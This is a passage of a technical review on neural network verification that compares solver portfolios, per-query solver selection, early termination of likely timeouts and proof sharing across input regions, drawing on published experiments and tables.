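| Four tuned settings | 4 | 9,600 s | 15.0% | 8,478 |

König reports that the portfolio (last row) reduced CPU time by an average factor of 4.7 compared with Gurobi on 32 cores, as MIPVerify's developers had used it (first row). Compared with default Gurobi on one core, the factor is 2.4.

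The CPU-time scores also count each timeout as ten times the limit, a common practice in research on tuning algorithms, and leave out queries that no method solved. For Venus on the robust classifier, the default setting timed out on 379 queries that the portfolio solved, and these timeouts make up almost 90% of the default's score. König gives enough detail to estimate the averages with each timeout counted at the limit instead, and the next table does this for the four comparisons that had a single baseline.

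| Verifier and networks | Solved only by the portfolio | Solved only by the default | Reported factor | Factor with timeouts counted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, second digit classifier | 44 | 25 | 1.6 | about 1.5 |
| Venus, robust digit classifier | 379 | 15 | 10.3 | about 3 |
| Venus, second digit classifier | 115 | 10 | 7.3 | about 3.4 |
| Venus, ACAS Xu | 1 | 0 | 3.0 | about 1.2 |

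The portfolios clearly helped, but it is more realistic to expect a gain of a factor of 3 than 10. On ACAS Xu, most of the reported gain comes from one query. Even the corrected factors understate the gain on queries where the default timed out.

Venus normally adds its own extra constraints (cuts) to the program and turns off some of Gurobi's. For the portfolio, König turned off Venus's cuts and let SMAC tune Gurobi's. Part of Venus's gain may therefore come from turning off its cuts rather than from the tuning. The experiment had no baseline with only that change, so it can't separate the two effects.

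The tuning time also counts. On the robust classifier, the Venus portfolio saved roughly 880 seconds of CPU time per query, so even if the 192 hours of tuning used only one core, it would take nearly 800 similar queries to save as much time as the tuning used. That is reasonable for a test set of 9,816 images but not for a single hard query. Tuning also needs training queries that some setting can solve. MIPVerify timed out on more than 80% of the ACAS Xu queries, which left SMAC with almost nothing to learn from, so König did not tune MIPVerify on them.

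### How far different verifiers complement one another

König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, compared eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers and found that none was best on every query. The main test used 100 images per classifier, a maximum change of 0.012 per pixel and a time limit of one hour. The five CPU verifiers had one core and 3 GB of memory each, and all eight ran with default settings.

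The next table covers the ReLU networks without pooling layers, with 2,500 queries each for MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. "Alone" means no other verifier in the same group (CPU or GPU) solved the query.

| Verifier | MNIST solved | Alone | CIFAR-10 solved | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSB (CPU) | 358 | 23 | 307 | 0 |
| Marabou (CPU) | 1,001 | 20 | 400 | 0 |
| Neurify (CPU) | 871 | 26 | 915 | 119 |
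| nnenum (CPU) | 1,754 | 18 | 76 | 8 |
| VeriNet (CPU) | 1,799 | 16 | 841 | 31 |
| **Any CPU verifier** | 1,913 | | 972 | |
| BaDNB (GPU) | 1,188 | 8 | 2,332 | 250 |
| α,β-CROWN (GPU) | 2,247 | 0 | 1,828 | 7 |
| MN-BaB (GPU) | 2,103 | 18 | 1,639 | 20 |
| **Any GPU verifier** | 2,308 | | 2,364 | |

The verifiers complement one another, but the best one in each group solved between 94% and 99% of the queries that the whole group solved. König also estimated how many queries two CPU verifiers would solve with half an hour each, the same total CPU budget as one verifier with an hour. On MNIST, VeriNet and nnenum would solve 1,817 queries, compared with 1,799 for VeriNet alone. On CIFAR-10, Neurify and VeriNet would solve 963, compared with 915 for Neurify alone.

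Many of the differences between verifiers come from errors rather than from search. Each CPU verifier failed with an error on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 CIFAR-10 queries, often because it did not support the network's structure. All of BaDNB's 1,312 failures on MNIST were also errors of this kind. A portfolio protects against such failures, but so does a short trial of each tool on the network in question.

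König and colleagues also rate verifiers by their Shapley value, which here means dividing one point for each solved query equally among the verifiers that solved it. They treat high values for two verifiers as a sign that they complement each other, but two tools that solved the same queries would both score well. On MNIST, α,β-CROWN has the highest Shapley value of the GPU verifiers, although it solved no query that the other two both missed. The number of extra queries a second solver would solve is a more useful guide to choosing one.

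Marabou's results show how much that number can depend on the queries. Over nine sizes of pixel change, from 0.004 to 0.04, Marabou solved 9,457 of the MNIST queries, far fewer than VeriNet's 15,800. But it was the only CPU verifier to solve 784 of them, the highest such count among the CPU verifiers. Its advantage was on queries with larger pixel changes.

### What competition results add

These rankings are out of date. Of the eight verifiers, only α,β-CROWN and nnenum entered the 2026 competition. α,β-CROWN won, as it had in 2025, and nnenum came eleventh of 13. Kaulen and colleagues report that nnenum came sixth of seven in 2025.

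Competition results look different because teams adapt their tools to the benchmarks in advance. In König's analysis of the 2022 results, α,β-CROWN dominated the GPU verifiers, and neither of the other two was the only one to solve any query. The best partner for α,β-CROWN was Marabou, a different kind of tool. On convolutional networks, Marabou solved 122 queries to α,β-CROWN's 312, but it was the only entrant, with or without a GPU, to solve 36 of its 122.

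An overall ranking can't show whether this is still true, because two tools with equal scores may have solved the same queries or different ones. The organisers publish results for each query, so users can take the benchmark closest to their own problem and count the queries that a second tool solved and the first didn't.

Adding a second solver may help less today because many competition entrants already combine several methods. α,β-CROWN uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks. Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, combines bound propagation, several ways of enclosing sets of values, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a GPU. NNV, which came fifth, first looks for counterexamples and then tries increasingly precise analyses, much like a portfolio that runs its solvers in turn. Agate, an early prototype that came last, runs a counterexample search and a branch-and-bound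 search in parallel.

### Auto-Verify

*Auto-Verify* (Spek, 2023) introduces a program of the same name for building and running portfolios of whole verifiers. The program gives α,β-CROWN, nnenum, VeriNet and Oval-BaB (the toolkit that contains BaDNB) a common interface and uses Hydra to choose among them. In each round, Hydra first selects a verifier and can then tune its settings. When the portfolio runs, Auto-Verify divides the CPU cores equally among the verifiers and gives each verifier that needs a GPU one of its own.

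Spek compared portfolios with single verifiers on a machine with 32 cores and two GPUs. A single verifier had the whole machine, while the members of a portfolio shared it, so the wall-clock times were measured on equal hardware. The time limit was five minutes per query, or ten minutes for TLL, a set of 32 queries about networks with a special structure.

| Queries | α,β-CROWN, the best single verifier | Portfolio, default settings | Portfolio, tuned settings |
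|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (2,500) | 55,210 s, 99 timeouts | 36,929 s, 92 timeouts | 40,024 s, 104 timeouts |
| CIFAR-10 (3,300) | 168,240 s, 482 timeouts | 152,958 s, 430 timeouts | 265,894 s, 808 timeouts |
| TLL (32) | 6,213 s, 10 timeouts | 6,188 s, 10 timeouts | 6,169 s, 10 timeouts |

With default settings, the portfolio was 1.5 times faster than α,β-CROWN on MNIST, 1.1 times faster on CIFAR-10 and no faster on TLL. On MNIST, it saved 18,281 seconds, of which at most 2,100 came from having seven fewer timeouts. The rest came mostly from easy queries, which nnenum often answered a few seconds sooner. The median time fell from 9.4 to 2.5 seconds. On CIFAR-10, nearly all the time saved came from having 52 fewer timeouts.

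The tuned portfolios did worse on both image sets. Spek blames long running times, varied queries and verifiers that crash under unusual settings. α,β-CROWN, for example, failed with an error in 30% of trials with random settings. Hydra also had only 24 hours per portfolio, compared with König's 192.

Another possible explanation is a bug that Cotino (2025) found in *Investigating the effectiveness of complementary NNENUM portfolios for neural network verification*. The bug made Auto-Verify run every member of a portfolio with its default settings, regardless of what Hydra had chosen. If it already existed when Spek ran the experiments, the "tuned" portfolios actually ran with default settings. The CIFAR-10 results are consistent with this, because that portfolio's two versions of α,β-CROWN were fastest on 49% and 47% of the solved queries, close to the even split expected from identical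 copies.

Cotino fixed the bug and built portfolios of one, two or three tuned settings of nnenum for MNIST networks, again with 24 hours of tuning on 32 cores. All of them did worse than nnenum's default. The default took 47 seconds on average and timed out on 143 queries. A single tuned setting took between 79 and 84 seconds, with at least 374 timeouts, and three settings took between 78 and 82 seconds, with at least 320. (The published figures for one and two settings are identical, which looks like a copying error.)

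Sharing the cores can't be the main reason, because the single tuned setting had all of them and was still slower, even on the queries used for tuning. This means the search for settings must have gone wrong, and Cotino suggests it may have had too little time. A simple precaution is to keep the default setting in the portfolio, as König's method allowed, and to compare the portfolio with the default on new queries before relying on it.

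### One solver with different random seeds

The simplest portfolio needs no tuning or second tool. In Marabou's portfolio mode, described by Wu and colleagues, each worker solves the same query with a different random seed. At each node of its search, Marabou makes random choices as it looks for values that satisfy all the constraints, repeatedly reducing a measure of how far the current values violate the ReLUs. The results of this process influence which neuron it splits next, so different seeds can lead to different search trees.

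Running a solver with several seeds at once helps more when solving times vary widely. Suppose half of all seeds take 10 seconds on a query and the other half take 1,000. One run takes 505 seconds on average. With four seeds, the chance that all are slow is 1 in 16, so the average wait for the first to finish is 15/16 × 10 + 1/16 × 1,000, or about 72 seconds. The four runs together use about 288 seconds of CPU time, still less than the single run. But if every seed takes about 500 seconds, the wait hardly changes and the CPU time quadruples.

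As with splitting, luck matters more on SAT queries than on UNSAT ones. On an UNSAT query, a different seed helps only if it leads to a smaller tree. A user can estimate the benefit by running a few typical queries with five or ten seeds each and comparing each query's fastest time with its average.

### More solvers or more splitting

With a fixed number of cores, each additional solver leaves fewer for splitting. If splitting gave a speedup proportional to the number of cores, giving half of them to a second solver would double the time on every query where the first is faster. The second would have to be more than twice as fast as the first on enough of the other queries to make up for the lost time.

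Splitting a query across cores often yields far less than a linear speedup. PICID, for example, was only 1.8 times faster with 16 cores on UNSAT queries from ACAS Xu. Running it on one core would free 15 cores for other solvers, and a second solver that is often three times faster would be a better use of some of them.

König's experiments allow two direct comparisons between running several solvers on a query and dividing one solver's work among the cores. For MIPVerify on four cores, four tuned copies of Gurobi with one core each solved 378 queries that a single copy using all four cores did not, but failed to solve 109 that the single copy solved. For Venus on two cores, two tuned settings, each working on the whole query, were faster than two workers sharing it, by the corrected factors of 3.4 on the second digit classifier and 1.2 on ACAS Xu. Both results favour running several solvers,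 but only with tuned settings and at most four cores.

For untuned tools, Spek's results suggest starting with two verifiers that use different hardware, such as α,β-CROWN on the GPU and nnenum on the CPU. These barely compete for resources, whereas two GPU verifiers on one card would have to share its memory. Similarly, in König's analysis of the 2022 competition, the best partner for the leading GPU tool ran on a CPU.

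A third or fourth solver usually adds much less, so further cores are better used for splitting. Only splitting can help with queries that no available solver can solve on its own. On König's robust digit classifier, nearly 1,400 of 10,000 queries timed out both with default Gurobi on four cores and with the tuned portfolio. Running more copies with the same time limit would help with those queries only if one copy had a much better setting.

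## Choosing a solver for each query and stopping hopeless runs

A portfolio of four solvers uses four cores on every query, and the work of three is wasted. In *per-instance selection*, a program predicts which solver will be fastest and runs only that one, so it needs one core. This has worked well for Boolean logic and integer programming, but it brought no gain in the main test on neural network queries. Predicting whether a run will finish within its time limit has proved easier, and stopping the runs that are unlikely to finish can save most of the processor time in a large batch.

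### How a selector works

The candidates are usually the members of a portfolio, built as in the previous section.

1. Run every candidate on a set of training queries and record the times.
2. Compute some *features* of each training query, meaning numbers that may be related to its difficulty, such as the number of unstable neurons.
3. For each candidate, train a model that predicts its time, or its chance of success, from the features.
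4. For a new query, compute the features and run the candidate with the best prediction.

A selector has to beat the best single solver, and it can at most match an ideal selector that always picks the fastest one. The usual measure is how much of the gap between their total times it closes, as a percentage. In the earlier example with three solvers and five queries, the best single solver took 1,730 seconds and the ideal selector 380. Suppose a selector chooses correctly on the first four queries but picks solver B for the fifth, where B times out after 1,000 seconds. Its total is 1,330 seconds, so it closes (1,730 − 1,330)/(1,730 − 380), or 30%, of the gap. Because of that one mistake, it also uses more CPU time than running all three solvers at once, which took 1,140 seconds.

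### Features and what they cost

The time a selector spends on features counts against it, so the best features are those that a verifier computes anyway.

| Feature | Where it comes from | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Number of layers, neurons and inputs, size of the region | The query itself | Almost none |
| Prediction margin: the gap between the two highest class scores on the original image | One run of the network | Almost none |
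| Attack margin: the same gap on the worst input that an attack finds | A search for counterexamples | None if the verifier starts with one |
| First bounds on the output, number of unstable neurons | Bound propagation | None if the verifier starts with it |
| Spread and variation of the gradient | Gradients at many sampled inputs | One extra pass through the network per sample |
| Structure of the mixed-integer program | Building and simplifying the program | Small for simple counts, large for simplification |
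| Progress of the search | Running the verifier for some seconds | The running time so far |

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) proposes five features that anyone can estimate without running a verifier. One measures how loose interval bounds are. If the smallest margin among the sampled inputs is M and interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of L, the feature is (M − L)/|M|. With M = 2 and L = −8, it is 5. Another estimates how many input dimensions matter. It sums the absolute values of the gradient's entries, squares that sum, and divides by the sum of the squared entries. A gradient of (3, 0, 0, 0) gives 9/9 = 1, and (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 16/4 = 4. The other three are M itself, the fraction of unstable neurons, and the number of clearly different gradients among the samples.

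These features can help explain timeouts. In one set of 30 queries about convolutional image classifiers, seven had gradients spread over more than 1,000 inputs, and no more than two of the five verifiers solved any one of them. The features also interact, since the fraction of unstable neurons had little effect on the timeout rate when only a few inputs mattered. Troxell and colleagues did not train a selector.

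### A test on Gurobi settings

Kareem (2023), in *Per-instance Algorithm Selection for MIP-based Neural Network Verification*, trained a model to choose among four Gurobi settings for each query. The settings came from König's experiments and included the default. The 10,000 queries, one per image, concerned the robust digit classifier, and each had a limit of 9,600 seconds. Kareem computed two sets of features of the mixed-integer programs, 81 with the solver CPLEX and 363 with the solver SCIP. The program AutoFolio then had 48 hours to choose and tune the selection model, which Kareem tested on queries not used in training.

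Every variant of the selector did slightly worse than the best single setting. With each timeout counted as ten times the limit, the best single setting averaged 16,483 seconds and the selector between 16,503 and 16,610, so the share of the gap closed was between −1% and −8%. The selector picked the fastest setting for 29% to 32% of the queries, while always picking the setting that was most often fastest would have been right for 33%.

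The selector fell short because the ordinary features did not predict running times well enough. The typical error was 0.69 with the SCIP features and 0.92 with the CPLEX features. If these errors are on the base-ten logarithmic scale usual in this field, the predictions were off by a factor of five to eight, which is enough to hide most differences between settings. When Kareem gave AutoFolio the true running times as features, it closed 99% of the gap, so the selection method was not the problem. The time spent computing features also mattered little, since excluding it changed the result by less than one percentage point.

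There was also little to gain, since the ideal choice averaged 14,831 seconds, only 10% less than the best single setting. Timeouts make up 96% of that setting's score. If each timeout were counted once, the ideal choice would be about 14% faster. Kareem suspects that the four settings were too similar. The test covers only one small network and one verifier, so selection might still work elsewhere.

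### Selecting among whole verifiers

Verifiers differ from one another more than settings of one solver do, but no published study appears to have trained a selector to choose a verifier for each query. Ladner and colleagues describe 13 tools in the 2026 competition and mention no such selector. The closest is NNV, whose developers choose which method it tries first on each benchmark based on the size of the network and its input.

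Software verification is well ahead of neural network verification in choosing a solver for each query. According to *CHCVerif* (2025), about a third of the entries in the 2025 software verification competition used selection or a portfolio, and *MFH* (2025) trains graph neural networks to choose a verification algorithm for each program.

According to König, one reason for the lack of such work on neural networks is that the verifiers in the timeout experiments below did not complement each other enough on the chosen benchmarks, perhaps because their developers had tuned them for those same benchmarks. This fits the earlier comparison of eight verifiers, in which the others added little to the best one in each group.

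Choosing one solver per benchmark is simpler than choosing one per query and may capture much of the gain. In tests by Troxell and colleagues on a 32-core server without GPUs, PyRAT solved 47 of 90 queries about fully connected digit classifiers and Marabou solved 38. On 30 queries about convolutional networks, Marabou solved 20 and PyRAT solved 8. Marabou was the best single verifier over both sets, with 58 solved, but using the better verifier for each set would have solved 67. A short trial could identify which verifier to use for each set.

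### Why timeouts are easier to predict than times

The search tree can double in size with every level, so a model that underestimates its depth by three levels may predict an eighth of the true time. On SAT queries, solving time also depends on luck, which adds to the error. For training queries that timed out, we know only that the true time exceeds the limit.

A timeout prediction only has to be right about whether the solving time exceeds the limit. If a query needs 30,000 seconds and the model predicts 3,000, the prediction is too low by a factor of ten but still correctly indicates that the query will exceed a 600-second limit.

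Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, tried to predict both running times and timeouts. They predicted running times from the features available after ten seconds. For α,β-CROWN on a fully connected digit classifier, the model explained 88% of the variation in times. For all three verifiers tested, it did worse on the Marabou benchmark than always predicting the average. Nearly every query in that benchmark either finished within ten seconds or timed out, and only 11 to 15 of 500 fell in between. This left almost no data for learning to predict running times, but it made timeouts easy to recognise. For α,β-CROWN, the timeout predictor identified 99% of them.

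### Stopping a run early

The method of Kaulen and colleagues checks a running verifier every ten seconds and stops it when success looks very unlikely.

1. Run the verifier on the training queries for the full 600 seconds. Record the features every ten seconds, and whether the verifier solved the query in the end.
2. For each checkpoint, train a classifier on the features at that moment. It consists of 200 decision trees and estimates the probability of a timeout.
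3. Run a new query for ten seconds. If it is still unsolved, apply the first classifier.
4. If the estimated probability is above a threshold θ, stop and answer "unknown". Otherwise continue to the next checkpoint and apply its classifier.

With θ = 0.99, nearly all 200 trees have to agree before the verifier stops. Training one classifier takes about 0.16 seconds.

Some features stay fixed during a run, such as the margins, the first bounds and the number of unstable neurons. Others describe the search so far: the number of subproblems, the fraction already proved, the depth of the tree, the current bounds on the whole query and the time the last GPU batch took. The search features mattered most. The first bounds helped mainly at early checkpoints, and the number of unstable neurons helped little, probably because no verifier gets near the bottom of the tree in 600 seconds. Kareem had also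 tried to predict timeouts, using features of the program before the main search, but the results were weaker.

The experiment tested α,β-CROWN, VeriNet and Oval on up to eleven benchmarks each, for a total of 27 verifier-benchmark combinations. Each benchmark had between 500 and 980 queries, and the networks included fully connected and convolutional networks and a vision transformer. With θ = 0.99, running time fell by an average of 64% per combination. The sum of the published hours fell by 77%, from 1,072 to 242 GPU-hours, because the combinations with the most timeouts also saved the most time. The verifiers solved 13,348 queries without early stopping and 41 fewer (0.3%) with it.

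That percentage is small partly because most solvable queries finish before the first checkpoint. Of the solvable queries still running at that point, the method wrongly stopped 5% on average, and about half for VeriNet on the Marabou benchmark.

The reported saving also leaves out the time spent on training runs. Kaulen and colleagues trained on four fifths of each benchmark and tested on the remaining fifth, rotating which fifth was used for testing. Someone with 1,000 new queries who ran 800 of them to the full time limit for training would save time only on the other 200, reducing the total running time by about 13%. The method is therefore best for a long series of similar queries, where earlier runs already provide the training data.

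### What a wrong stop costs

Stopping early never produces a false proof, because the classifier can only end a run with "unknown" and every SAT or UNSAT answer still comes from the verifier. Kareem also discusses a riskier idea, labeling a query SAT or UNSAT from its features alone. On queries that the default setting solved, such predictions were 98% accurate, but always guessing UNSAT would have been right 89% of the time. The predictions are not proofs, but a user could safely use them to decide which queries deserve a longer search for counterexamples.

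Stopping a query at the first checkpoint saves 590 seconds if it would have timed out, but otherwise loses an answer and saves only the time the query still needed, perhaps a few seconds. Whether early stopping is worthwhile depends mostly on how many queries would time out.

| Verifier and queries | Timeouts without early stopping | GPU-hours before and after | Answers lost | Saved per lost answer |
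|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oval, fully connected digit classifier | 560 of 947 | 94.7 and 3.6 | 1 | 91 hours |
| α,β-CROWN, Oval21 benchmark | 290 of 500 | 50.5 and 7.6 | 3 | 14 hours |
| VeriNet, Marabou benchmark | 324 of 500 | 54.3 and 6.4 | 8 | 6 hours |
| α,β-CROWN, small convolutional network | 1 of 980 | 1.3 and 1.0 | 10 | 1.6 minutes |

In the last case, only one query would have timed out, and the method saved a quarter of an hour but lost ten answers. Early stopping makes no sense on a benchmark where the verifier solves nearly every query.

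The threshold θ determines how much solving time is spent per answer. Suppose that at the first checkpoint a query still has a probability p of being solved. Each such query can run for up to 590 more seconds, so each answer takes up to 590/p seconds. If the estimated probabilities are accurate, that is 16 hours at θ = 0.99, where p is 0.01, 1.6 hours at θ = 0.9, and about 20 minutes at θ = 0.5. The totals over all 27 combinations are fairly close to these figures.

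| Threshold θ | GPU-hours | Answers lost | Saved per additional lost answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 1,072 | 0 | |
| 0.99 | 242 | 41 | 20 hours |
| 0.9 | 125 | 120 | 1.5 hours |
| 0.5 | 67 | 506 | 9 minutes |

For a rough estimate of how robust a network is, 0.9 may be good enough. Going down to 0.5 loses hundreds of answers and saves little time.

Unlike early stopping, a shorter fixed time limit needs no training. On the Marabou benchmark, a ten-second limit would take at most 1.4 GPU-hours, but it would lose all of the 11 to 15 queries that need longer. With early stopping, α,β-CROWN took 2.5 hours and lost one query.

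Both approaches rely on most answers coming early. However, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general software verifiers on the program code of neural networks and found that their correct answers were spread fairly evenly over the 900 seconds allowed. Stopping these verifiers early would probably lose many more answers.

### One solver or all of them at once

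Running all the solvers in parallel needs no features or training, and it would be as fast as choosing the best solver for each query if the solvers didn't slow each other down by competing for memory and caches. Kashgarani and Kotthoff (2021), in *Is Algorithm Selection Worth It?*, measured this slowdown with 39 solvers for Boolean logic on 381 formulas, using a machine with 32 cores. The share of runs that timed out rose from 47% with one solver running at a time to 69% with ten and 86% with 32. Fewer than 1% of the runs failed because memory ran out, so the additional failures came from slower runs.

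The next table gives the average scores, with each timeout counted as ten times the limit of 5,000 seconds.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ideal choice, one solver at a time | 9,256 |
| Better of two trained selectors, one solver at a time | 12,588 |
| Parallel portfolio, ten solvers at a time | 13,062 |
| Best single solver | 17,586 |
| Parallel portfolio, 32 solvers at a time | 21,674 |

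The selector closed 60% of the gap on one core, while the full portfolio on 32 cores did worse than the best single solver running alone. But the comparison slightly favours selection, because Kashgarani and Kotthoff left out 19 formulas whose features they could not compute within two hours. A parallel portfolio could have tried them, since it doesn't need features.

For neural network queries, however, running two solvers side by side is the better choice for now. No selector has yet beaten the best single solver, and useful portfolios have two to four members, few enough to keep contention low if they don't share a GPU. König suggests adding timeout prediction to stop portfolio members that are unlikely to finish. Stopping such runs would also reduce the time lost when a selector picks the wrong solver. If the selector in the five-query example had stopped solver B after 50 seconds and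 switched to C, which needs another 50, the total would have been 430 seconds instead of 1,330.

If selectors do improve, it will be tempting to give them many candidates. Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2020), in *Generalization in portfolio-based algorithm selection*, prove that this has a price. With κ settings in the portfolio and N training queries, the difference between a selector's average performance in training and on new queries can be as large as roughly

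√((d + κ)/N),

where d measures the complexity of the selector and the formula leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. Even for a very simple selector with a small d, a large κ leads to overfitting in the worst case. With many settings to choose from, some will suit particular training queries by chance, and the selector learns to rely on coincidences. Keeping the error constant as κ grows takes a proportionally larger training set.

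Balcan and colleagues also saw this in experiments with CPLEX on auction problems, where they measured search tree size. With 200,000 training problems, results on new problems kept improving up to ten settings, the most they tried with that many problems. With 1,000 or fewer, adding settings beyond a certain portfolio size made the results worse. Training sets for neural network verification are usually at the small end of this range, since each solver may run up to the full time limit on every training query. König's portfolios, for example, came from 184 queries per digit classifier. With so few queries, a selector should have only a handful of settings to choose from.

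## Sharing proofs between input regions

Portfolios and selectors treat every query separately, but many queries concern the same network, often the same image, and differ only in the input region. A verifier that has proved one of these queries can often prove others without passing them through the whole network. It stores a *template*, a set of values at an inner layer that it has already proved safe. If all the values that a later query can produce at that layer lie inside the template, that query is also UNSAT, and the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

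### Families of queries about one image

Patch robustness is a typical source of such families. An attacker may place a 2 × 2 patch anywhere on an image and give its pixels any values, and the label should not change. A 28 × 28 image has 27 × 27 = 729 positions for the patch. Each position defines its own region, in which the four patch pixels can take any value and the rest stay fixed. The image is safe only if all 729 queries are UNSAT.

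A single query can't easily cover all 729 regions. The smallest box that contains them lets every pixel take any value, so it includes every possible image, and no useful classifier gives every image the same label.

Families can be much larger if the attacker may change any three pixels, because a 28 × 28 image has about 80 million sets of three. The verifier Calzone therefore lets more than three pixels vary at once, as does its successor CoVerD, introduced in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024). A proof for a set of 30 free pixels also covers all 4,060 sets of three within it, so roughly 20,000 such proofs could in principle be enough. If a proof fails, the verifier tries smaller sets, which in practice produces tens or hundreds of thousands of queries per image.

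Rotations and changes of contrast or brightness also produce families of input regions. The bounds for the whole range of such a change are usually too loose for a proof, so the verifier splits the range into small pieces and proves each one.

### How one region comes to lie inside another

Two regions can overlap only slightly at the input and still end up one inside the other a layer later. Take an image with four pixels, each with the value 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and this small network:

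a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)

b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄ + 2)

y = a + b

Outputs with y < 2.8 are forbidden. A patch covers one pixel, so there are four patch queries. The table compares one of them with a region in which every pixel can change by up to 0.3.

| Region | x₁ | Other pixels | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel changes by up to 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 3.2 | 0.8 to 3.2 |
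| Patch on pixel 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 1.5 to 2.5 |

At the input, neither region contains the other, because the patch can turn pixel 1 fully black or white while the other region can change the remaining pixels. After one layer, the ranges for the patch lie well inside those for the other region, because each neuron sums contributions from all the pixels, and four changes of 0.3 can add up to more than one change of 0.5.

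In *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2022) called this *proof subsumption* and measured how often it happens. They used a digit classifier with five layers of 100 neurons, trained to be robust, and compared regions in which a random 2 × 2 patch changes with the region in which every pixel changes by up to 0.1. The patch region's values lay inside those of the other region in 61% of cases after the first layer and 83% after the fifth.

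They suggest two reasons for the increase. Bounds get looser from layer to layer, which makes the outer set larger. The network also gradually discards details of individual pixels and keeps what matters for the label, so different versions of the same digit become more alike. The second effect would be more useful, since loose bounds also make the template harder to prove.

In a convolutional network, each neuron in the early layers depends on only a small part of the image, so a patch can cover most of that part. Matches therefore become common only in later layers, where less computation is left to skip.

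### Making and matching a template

Fischer and colleagues use DeepZ, an incomplete verifier that passes *zonotopes* through the network. A zonotope is a set of neuron values that captures how the neurons vary together, which makes it a tighter approximation than a separate range for each neuron.

1. Use binary search to find the largest ε for which DeepZ can prove that the label stays the same when every pixel changes by up to ε.
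2. Take the zonotope for this region at layer k and compute its bounding box, meaning the lowest and highest value of each neuron.
3. Check whether DeepZ can prove the property for the whole box, starting from layer k. If not, shrink the box around its centre, again by binary search, until it can. This box is the template.
4. Pass each patch query through the network up to layer k and compute its bounding box there.
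5. If this box lies inside the template, the query is UNSAT. Otherwise, continue through the remaining layers as usual.

In the four-pixel example, the largest provable ε is 0.3. Both neurons are active in that region, so y = 2x₁ + 2x₃ + 2, which is at least 2.8. The bounding box also contains the point where a and b are both 0.8 and y is 1.6. No input in the region produces that point, but the box includes it because it doesn't record how a and b depend on each other. The verifier has to shrink the box to half its width, so that a and b each lie between 1.4 and 2.6 and y is at least 2.8 again. All four patch queries have ranges of 1.5 to 2.5, which fit inside this box, so they all match.

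Boxes lose precision but make matching fast. For a layer with 200 neurons, the verifier compares 200 lower and 200 upper bounds. Checking whether one general zonotope lies inside another can take exponential time. With polyhedra as templates, the check requires solving a linear program, which Fischer and colleagues considered too slow to do for every query.

A match is a valid proof because the verifier has shown that every point in the template leads to an allowed output, and the query's box, which contains all the values its inputs can produce at layer k, lies inside the template. The template can come from any method and need not be the largest possible, as long as the verifier has proved the final box. The network must be the same, unless additional checks carry the template over to a changed one, and the template must have been proved against all the outputs that the new query forbids.

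A template can never show that a query is SAT. If a match fails, the query could still be either SAT or UNSAT. The verifier then continues from layer k, so it proves at least as many queries as it would without templates.

### How much time a template can save

Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, give a formula for the speedup over the same verifier without templates:

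S = 1/(1 + λm/r + ηm/(Lν) − ρ(L − k)/L)

The symbols are:

- L, the number of layers in the network, and k, the layer with the templates
- ν, the time to pass one query through one layer
- r, the number of queries in the family, and m, the number of templates
- λ, the time to make one template, as a multiple of the time Lν for one full query
- η, the time to compare one query with one template
- ρ, the *match rate*, or the share of queries that match a template

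Without templates, verifying the family takes time rLν. With them, the verifier first takes λmLν to make the templates. Each query then takes kν to reach layer k and ηm for the comparisons. The fraction 1 − ρ of queries that match no template take another (L − k)ν each. Dividing the total by rLν gives the expression in the large brackets. Templates save time if ρ(L − k)/L, the fraction of the work they skip, is greater than the sum of the two overhead terms.

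Fischer and colleagues measured match rates of 85.6% and 27.1% for 2 × 2 patches on two networks with 200 neurons per layer, one for MNIST digits and one for CIFAR-10 photographs. If making and matching templates took no time, a seven-layer network with a template at layer 2 would have a speedup of 1/(1 − 0.856 × 5/7), or about 2.6, at the first rate and about 1.2 at the second. The table compares these upper limits with the measured speedups in average time per image.

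| Template at layer | MNIST: matched | Ceiling | Measured | CIFAR-10: matched | Ceiling | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.6% | 1.19 | 1.08 | 0.1% | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 85.6% | 2.57 | 1.83 | 27.1% | 1.24 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 94.1% | 2.16 | 1.72 | 33.7% | 1.24 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 95.2% | 1.69 | 1.49 | 34.4% | 1.17 | 1.32 |

On MNIST, layer 2 is the best place for a single template. Templates at later layers match more queries, but each match skips less work. A template at layer 2 cut the time per image from 2.10 to 1.15 seconds, and templates at both layers 2 and 3 cut it to 1.09 seconds.

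The measured speedup of 1.83 is well below the ceiling of 2.57. Based on published timings for this network, making the template took about as long as 20 ordinary queries, and each comparison took about 2.5% of a query's time. Including both reduces the predicted speedup to about 2.3. The first two layers also took 34% of the time rather than 2/7 (29%), which reduces the prediction to about 2.0. The queries that did not match may have been slower than average, which would explain some of the remaining gap.

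On CIFAR-10, the measured speedups exceed the ceiling, which shouldn't be possible if the templates alone caused them. At layer 1, almost no queries matched, yet the time still fell from 3.27 to 2.98 seconds, so something other than matching must have made the baseline slower. With 2.98 seconds as the baseline, the speedup at layer 2 is 1.18, just below the ceiling. At layers 3 and 4, the speedup is still slightly above the ceiling, probably because the formula assumes that every layer takes the same time.

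The formula also shows when a family of queries is too small to benefit from a template. With the MNIST figures for layer 2, a template saves more time than it takes to create only after about 35 queries. It is therefore worth creating for 729 queries, but ten related queries would be faster to run normally.

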